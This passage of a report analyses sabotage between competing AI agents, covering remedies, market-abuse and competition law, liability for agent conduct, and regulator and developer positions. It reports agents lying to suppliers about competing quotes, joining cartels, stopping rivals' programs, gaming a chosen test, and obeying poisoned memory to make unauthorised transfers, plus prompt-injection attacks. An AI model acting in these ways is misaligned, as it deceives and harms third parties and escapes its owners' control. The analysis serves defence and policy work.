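Even when no agent tries to deceive it, a detector can wrongly flag many honest agents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are sabotaging others. A detector that catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents will flag 90 saboteurs and 495 honest agents. Automatically suspending every flagged agent would harm far more honest agents than saboteurs.

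The program in *Institutional AI* avoided false reports by using only market data, and it blocked 244 suspensions requested by its own rules because the evidence had not lasted long enough. But competitors can influence market data too. If one of two firms stops selling a good, the other controls that market without having changed anything, and a program that measures concentration might flag it.

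An organiser can reduce the danger by checking complaints against records that neither side controls, and by starting with a warning or a temporary limit that it can reverse. It can also penalise complaints that it shows to be deliberately false, but penalising every mistaken complaint would discourage honest victims from coming forward, because they often have incomplete evidence.

### Making a truce hold

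Agents can also settle a conflict themselves, as many did in the migration experiment. A truce without outside enforcement lasts only while each agent would lose more than it gains by breaking it. If an agent would gain 10 by breaking a truce and then lose 2 in every later round, it has reason to keep the truce only if it expects more than five further rounds. Two agents that will never meet again need some other guarantee.

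The most direct guarantee against sabotage is to give the disputed permissions to an arbiter. If only the arbiter can install a new version of the software, an agent that changes its mind cannot overwrite its rival's work on its own. The arbiter could be a person or, for routine disputes, another program, which would need protection from persuasion and prompt injection by the agents it judges.

If the agents want to settle the matter with a test, somebody without a stake should choose the measures before anyone sees results. Otherwise an agent can pick a test it expects to win, as the Rust agent did. The owners should also agree to accept the result, because an agent may have no authority to give up what its user asked for.

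Appealing to a human avoids that last problem but takes time, and the rules have to cover what happens in the meantime. If the current version stays in place, the agent that installed it benefits from the delay. Restoring the version from before the conflict gives neither side that advantage, if that version still works.

### Which remedy reaches which harm

Most remedies address only one or two of the five routes to harm. The exceptions are changes to the payoff, which can weaken the motive for any kind of sabotage, and sanctions, which can apply to any act that leaves good evidence.

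| Remedy | Harm it can reduce | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller prize gaps and pay for own output | All five routes, if the motive is to finish ahead | Fights over scarce resources, or attacks made out of fear |
| Random assignment and trimmed scores | Unfair marks from a rival who acts as a judge | False claims that reach every judge |
| Separate accounts, permissions and quotas | Stopped programs, lockouts and flooding | Harmful moves, messages, orders and prices |
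| Batch auctions, cancellation fees, resting times and hidden prices | False orders on an exchange | Attacks on software and lies in negotiations |
| Signed identities, deposits and sanctions | Acts that leave reliable records | Planted evidence, and acts that look like ordinary competition |
| Arbiters and agreed tests | Conflicts that both sides know about | Sabotage that the victim has not noticed |

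An organiser cannot easily prevent moves and messages that make a rival's model fail, because players must be free to move and negotiators must be free to write. Matching each player with many opponents limits how much it can gain from an attack trained against one of them. It is also hard to stop agents from raising a rival's costs. A first-price auction stops a losing bidder from setting the winner's price, but no rule in the table would stop an agent from becoming its rival's main supplier and then overcharging it.

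## Law and standards of fair competition for AI agents

When an organiser's rules don't cover a situation, what an agent may do to a rival depends on the general law and on what competitors owe one another.

### Purpose or permission

Competitors are exempt from some ordinary moral duties. A petrol station owner, for example, can cut prices without considering how the owner across the street would feel. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath argued that society accepts this because people outside the contest benefit. Competition between sellers lowers prices for buyers, and those prices reflect how scarce each good is. Competitors don't have to aim at these benefits, but their methods must be consistent with them.

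Heath uses sport to explain the limit. An athlete who trains hard forces rivals to train harder, which burdens them but produces better performances. In 1994 a member of the figure skater Tonya Harding's entourage attacked Harding's main rival, Nancy Kerrigan. The attack also improved Harding's chances, but it did not serve the purpose of a skating competition, which is to find the best skater.

Heath derives several rules for business from this. A firm should not exploit market failures, such as a customer's ignorance or its own market power. It should obey regulations even when the fine is smaller than the profit from breaking them, and it should not use loopholes. A rival's dirty tactics may excuse a firm that copies them, but they do not justify the copying. Because these rules restrict methods rather than motives, they can apply to a program without anyone deciding whether programs have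 intentions.

Albert Carr defended a more permissive view in the Harvard Business Review in 1968. In the extracts in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he writes that the "ethics of business are game ethics" and compares business bluffing to bluffing in poker. A lecture outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, adds his premise that anyone who refuses to use accepted practices is at a serious disadvantage. In its simplest form, the view is that anything the rules permit is fair.

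The philosopher David Gauthier gave the permissive view an economic basis, arguing that a perfectly competitive market needs no morality because self-interest already produces the best result. Heath replies that real markets always have information gaps and costs that fall on outsiders, and that a nearly perfect market will not necessarily produce a nearly perfect result.

### A bluff, a supply cut-off and a false order

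Suppose an agent would pay up to $1.35 for a can of soda but tells the seller that $1.00 is its final offer. Heath allows hard bargaining and treats such posturing as normal between one buyer and one seller. If the agent instead invents a lower quote from another supplier, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Andon Labs' simulation, it deceives the seller about a fact, which Heath forbids. The permissive view allows the false final offer, and it also allows the invented quote unless a rule or custom prohibits it. Its defenders can say that everyone expects such lies, but people can expect a lie without agreeing to it. Heath cites Arthur Applbaum's example of people who buy a used car fully expecting the dealer to deceive them about its defects.

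Whether cutting off a rival's supply is fair depends more on the market. If the rival can buy elsewhere at the same price, the agent has merely chosen its customers. If the agent controls the only source and gives up profitable sales to weaken the rival, it is exploiting market power, and Heath's rules would seem to forbid the cut-off. Under the permissive view, the two cases are alike unless a contract or law distinguishes them.

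The two views differ most over spoofing, or placing false orders. On Heath's account, spoofing is unfair even on an exchange with no rule against it, because it makes prices less informative, and producing informative prices is one of a market's main purposes. The permissive view considers it fair until the exchange bans it.

This is a serious weakness when the competitors are AI agents, because a learning program may find a harmful tactic before anyone thinks to forbid it, as the network in the 1997 tournament did. Heath's ban on loopholes covers actions that are legal only because nobody foresaw them.

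The permissive view does give competitors clear notice of what they may do. Judging conduct by a market's purpose is less certain, and even the judges in the Norwegian trading case disagreed. Heath admits that competitive pressure would probably prevent any company from meeting all these standards soon. Endörfer and Larue (2022) object in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that his approach still does not rule out significant harms, even in perfectly competitive markets. Purpose is therefore a better guide for writing an agent's instructions or drafting new rules than for punishing someone who broke no published rule.

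Heath's permission to compete also applies only between firms. Inside a firm, people owe one another more cooperation, even if they are rivals for a promotion. Agents that one company runs on the same computer are more like colleagues than competitors, so they would have less excuse for locking one another out than agents of competing companies would.

### Market-abuse law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in United States futures markets. The U.S. Code (2024), title 7, section 6c(a)(5)(C), defines spoofing as placing a bid or an offer while intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it.

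In 2013 the CFTC explained that violating this provision requires the forbidden intent, so recklessness, negligence or an accident is not enough. A single order can break the law, and a trader whose false order is partly filled may still be guilty. The agency's examples include sending or cancelling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system or delay another person's trades, so the ban can cover slowing a rival down as well as misleading it.

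Two neighbouring provisions require less proof of intent. One forbids trading with "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, when an exchange sets the price used to settle contracts. The CFTC says that bids that send false signals can violate it even if nobody trades against them. A firm that recklessly let an agent place such bids then might be liable even if it never intended the agent to cancel them. The other forbids buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, and requires no intent.

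European law is concerned mainly with the effects of behaviour. Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour likely to set an abnormal or artificial price. Traders can defend themselves by showing they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice.

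Article 12 names algorithmic trading. Placing, changing or cancelling orders counts as manipulation if it misleads by disrupting the trading system, making genuine orders harder to identify or creating a false signal. Because this test concerns effects, an agent's order could meet it even if nobody at the firm wanted to deceive anyone. Spreading false rumours or supplying false figures to a benchmark counts only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

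### Testing before an algorithm trades

The EU also regulates firms that run trading algorithms, through Article 17 of the MiFID II directive and technical standards called RTS 6. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets authority, explains what supervisors should expect.

A firm must test each algorithm before use and after every material change. Retraining a machine-learning component can be such a change, and many small adjustments can add up to one. The firm's systems must handle twice its highest trading volume of the previous six months. The firm must also limit the price, size and number of orders in ways that individual traders cannot override, and it must review its algorithms and controls every year. A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with these rules.

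Many of these controls are better at catching errors than deception. A price limit stops an agent that accidentally bids ten times the market price, but a spoofer's false bids can look reasonable. Tests for abusive behaviour are more relevant, although they can find only what the testers think to look for. The EU's AI Act adds little at present because, as ESMA notes, it does not classify algorithmic trading as high-risk.

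### Why a small firm may escape competition law

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, forbids firms from monopolising a market or attempting to. Monopolisation requires both monopoly power and conduct that wrongly excludes competitors. An attempt requires wrongful conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position, even unintentionally. Courts usually presume that a firm is dominant if it has at least half the market.

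Suppose twenty online shops each sell 5% of the coffee in a market, and one shop's agent crashes another's pricing program every morning. Neither provision applies, because the attacker is far from being a monopoly. Rules against anticompetitive agreements do not apply either, because the attacker acted alone. This is reasonable as competition law, since customers can still choose among the other nineteen shops, but the shop that loses its morning sales is harmed just as much as if a monopolist had attacked it.

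Whether Section 2 or Article 102 applies depends on how a court defines the market. Two vending machines in one building might split a market between them, or they might be a tiny part of a market that includes every nearby café. Under the wider definition, an agent that ran one machine and disrupted the other's supplies would probably be too small for either provision to apply.

Some countries fill part of this gap. Germany's Act against Unfair Competition forbids the targeted obstruction of competitors, whatever the size of the firm. German courts ask whether the aim was to drive the competitor out, or whether the obstruction left it unable to present its goods properly on the market through its own efforts. The second test is similar to the distinction between outperforming a rival and sabotaging it, and it does not require a finding of intent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission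 Act broadly bans "unfair methods of competition", but only the commission can enforce the ban, so an injured competitor cannot sue under it.

### Computer misuse, interference and disparagement

The shop with the crashed pricing program has a better claim under computer-misuse law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly sends code or commands that intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. It also covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, or in some cases causes damage without being at fault for it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids intentionally or recklessly impairing a computer's operation through acts one knows are unauthorised.

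Authorisation is harder to judge on a shared machine. The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment could stop one another's programs without breaking in. But permission to use a machine does not include permission to damage other people's work on it, and the American offence of intentional damage does not require a break-in.

These laws fit less well when the attack consists of moves or messages. The American act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Crashing a server clearly qualifies. A prompt injection that makes a negotiating agent reveal its lowest price leaves the software running and the data intact, so a court would have to decide whether misusing the model's instructions impairs the system's integrity. The ring attack on KataGo would be even harder to classify as damage because it used only moves allowed by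 the rules of Go.

A competitor can also sue for interference with its contracts or business relations. American courts generally require the interference to be intentional and improper. They allow a firm to attract a rival's customers through ordinary competition, but not by fraud, threats or other wrongful means. If an agent lied to a supplier about a rival's unpaid bills, the lie could count as improper means, but the rival would still have to show that somebody intended the interference.

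In a disparagement claim, the victim must typically prove that a damaging statement was false, that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that it caused financial loss. The Lanham Act, a US federal law, covers false statements in commercial advertising about the advertiser's own or another firm's goods, and it does not require intent. Falsely stating on a product page that a competitor had closed might qualify, but a private message to one supplier probably would not count as advertising.

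### The problem of intent

Many of these rules ask what somebody intended, knew or ignored.

| Rule | State of mind it requires |
|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order |
| US rule on the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
| EU ban on misleading orders and trades | None, though the trader may show a legitimate reason |
| EU ban on false rumours and benchmark figures | The person knew or ought to have known |
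| US attempted monopolisation | Specific intent to monopolise |
| EU abuse of dominance | None |
| British law on impairing a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness |
| US civil claim for interference | Intent |
| US law on false advertising | None |

Michael Coscia's instructions to a programmer helped prove his intent, but a firm that trained an agent like the one in Byrd's simulation might have told it only to make money. The agent's written reasoning may contain a plan to harm a rival, but the agent is not a person whom a court can punish, and its plan does not show that anyone at the firm intended the harm.

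A court could consider what the deployer, the firm using the agent, later learned about the agent's conduct. A firm that sees its agent repeatedly mislead rivals and leaves it running has in effect chosen that conduct. This approach has the advantage of staying close to existing law, but it can reward firms for not checking what their agents do. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but this helps only if the firm already suspected the truth. A firm may also see thousands of cancelled orders without realising that any were deceptive.

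Under a negligence standard, a firm would be liable for harm its agent caused if a reasonably careful firm would have foreseen and prevented it, much as Article 12 already treats false benchmark figures. However, nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an agent that can invent its own tactics, and a small business can hardly inspect a model it rents from a large developer. Under ordinary negligence law, courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as lost sales.

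Strict liability would make the deployer pay for its agent's sabotage regardless of fault, roughly as employers often pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. Suppose testing an agent costs $20,000 a year and reduces the chance of $1 million in harm to a rival from 5% to 1%, preventing an average of $40,000 in harm. Under a law that requires intent, a firm that never asked for sabotage saves money by not testing. Under strict liability, the firm would spend $20,000 on testing to avoid an average of $40,000 in damages. If victims can identify the attacker only a quarter of the time, testing saves the firm only $10,000 in damages, and it again has no financial reason to test.

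The main difficulty with strict liability is deciding what conduct it should cover. Stopping a rival's server is easy to recognise, but a false order differs from an honest one mainly in that the trader intends to cancel it. Traders cancel most orders, so punishing cancellation regardless of intent would punish ordinary trading. Article 12 partly solves this by basing liability on misleading effects and allowing a defence of legitimate reasons.

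Supervisors can enforce duties to test and monitor, like those in MiFID II, without proving intent. They can check whether a firm tested its agent, kept records and could switch it off. But a firm may learn to pass inspections without making its agent much safer, and compliance costs fall most heavily on small firms. These duties also don't compensate a competitor ruined by the agent of a firm that complied fully.

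These answers work better together than separately. Criminal punishment should still require intent or something close to it. Strict liability suits acts that are easy to identify, such as disabling a rival's software. Misleading trading orders are better judged by their effects, with a defence available. Duties to test agents can reduce the number of cases that reach court. European financial law already comes close to this combination, but agents that run shops or write software face no comparable duties.

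### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) described the risks of firms letting advanced AI models trade with more autonomy. The models might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies in a way that triggers or amplifies price movements. They might also learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Manipulation could emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness", which raises the problem of intent.

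The paper presented these as possibilities and said that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be in widespread use. It cited existing rules on market conduct and a British regime that makes individual managers accountable. The paper focused on the stability of the financial system, so an agent that exploited one competitor's weakness without disturbing the wider market would not raise the same concern.

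A year later, members of parliament accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed, and according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden wrote that the Bank was running simulations and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The simulations were to focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once, so they may reveal little about attacks by one agent on another.

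The Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) made more specific proposals the same month. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) suggests that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. If the agent creates further agents, they should inherit its regulatory status. This would make it harder for an owner to disown a harmful agent, but it would not settle what intent the sponsor must have had to be held liable.

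The AFM also discusses attacks on the data a rival's model uses. Someone might move prices without placing a misleading order by planting false posts in online forums that trading models use as data. Article 12 already covers "any other behaviour" that gives false signals, but the regulator thinks this phrase may need reinterpreting to cover poisoned data. In another example, researchers planted malicious instructions in the stored memory of cryptocurrency agents. The agents could then make unauthorised transfers long afterwards, while treating the transfers as consistent with their goals.

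Regulators still discuss trading between autonomous agents mainly as a future possibility, and the AFM calls it hypothetical. The Norwegian and Ethereum cases come closer to addressing it because the targets were programs. But people chose the tactics in both cases, so neither court had to decide who is responsible when an agent chooses its own tactics.

### What developers ask of their models

A developer can forbid conduct that the law does not prohibit. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training them, says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but not represent that side's interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion if they prove hostile. The constitution also lists not harming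 or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional.

The document also discusses how to judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, contrasting methods that people widely accept as fair, such as building better products, with fraud, coercion and deception. This is close to Heath's position, since it allows hard competition but not dishonest methods.

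In the earlier examples, these principles would let Claude keep its highest price secret but would rule out inventing a competing quote or using false orders. They give less guidance on a supply cut-off, because a supplier can refuse a customer openly and honestly, and business normally causes some harm to competitors. Claude would have to judge whether the refusal was ordinary trade or an attempt to cripple the rival.

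OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells models to treat instructions inside web pages, files and tool results as information, not commands, unless someone with authority has said otherwise. This is mainly a defence against manipulation. The September 2025 version also tells agents to stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects, which would count against shutting down another program to finish a task.

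A model trained on such principles can still violate them. Claude Opus 5 joined cartels in the Vending-Bench Arena six months after Anthropic published its constitution, and Opus 5.5 later lied to suppliers. A competitor harmed by such conduct normally cannot sue to enforce the developer's principles, so it has to rely on the developer to retrain the model or on the law to hold someone responsible.
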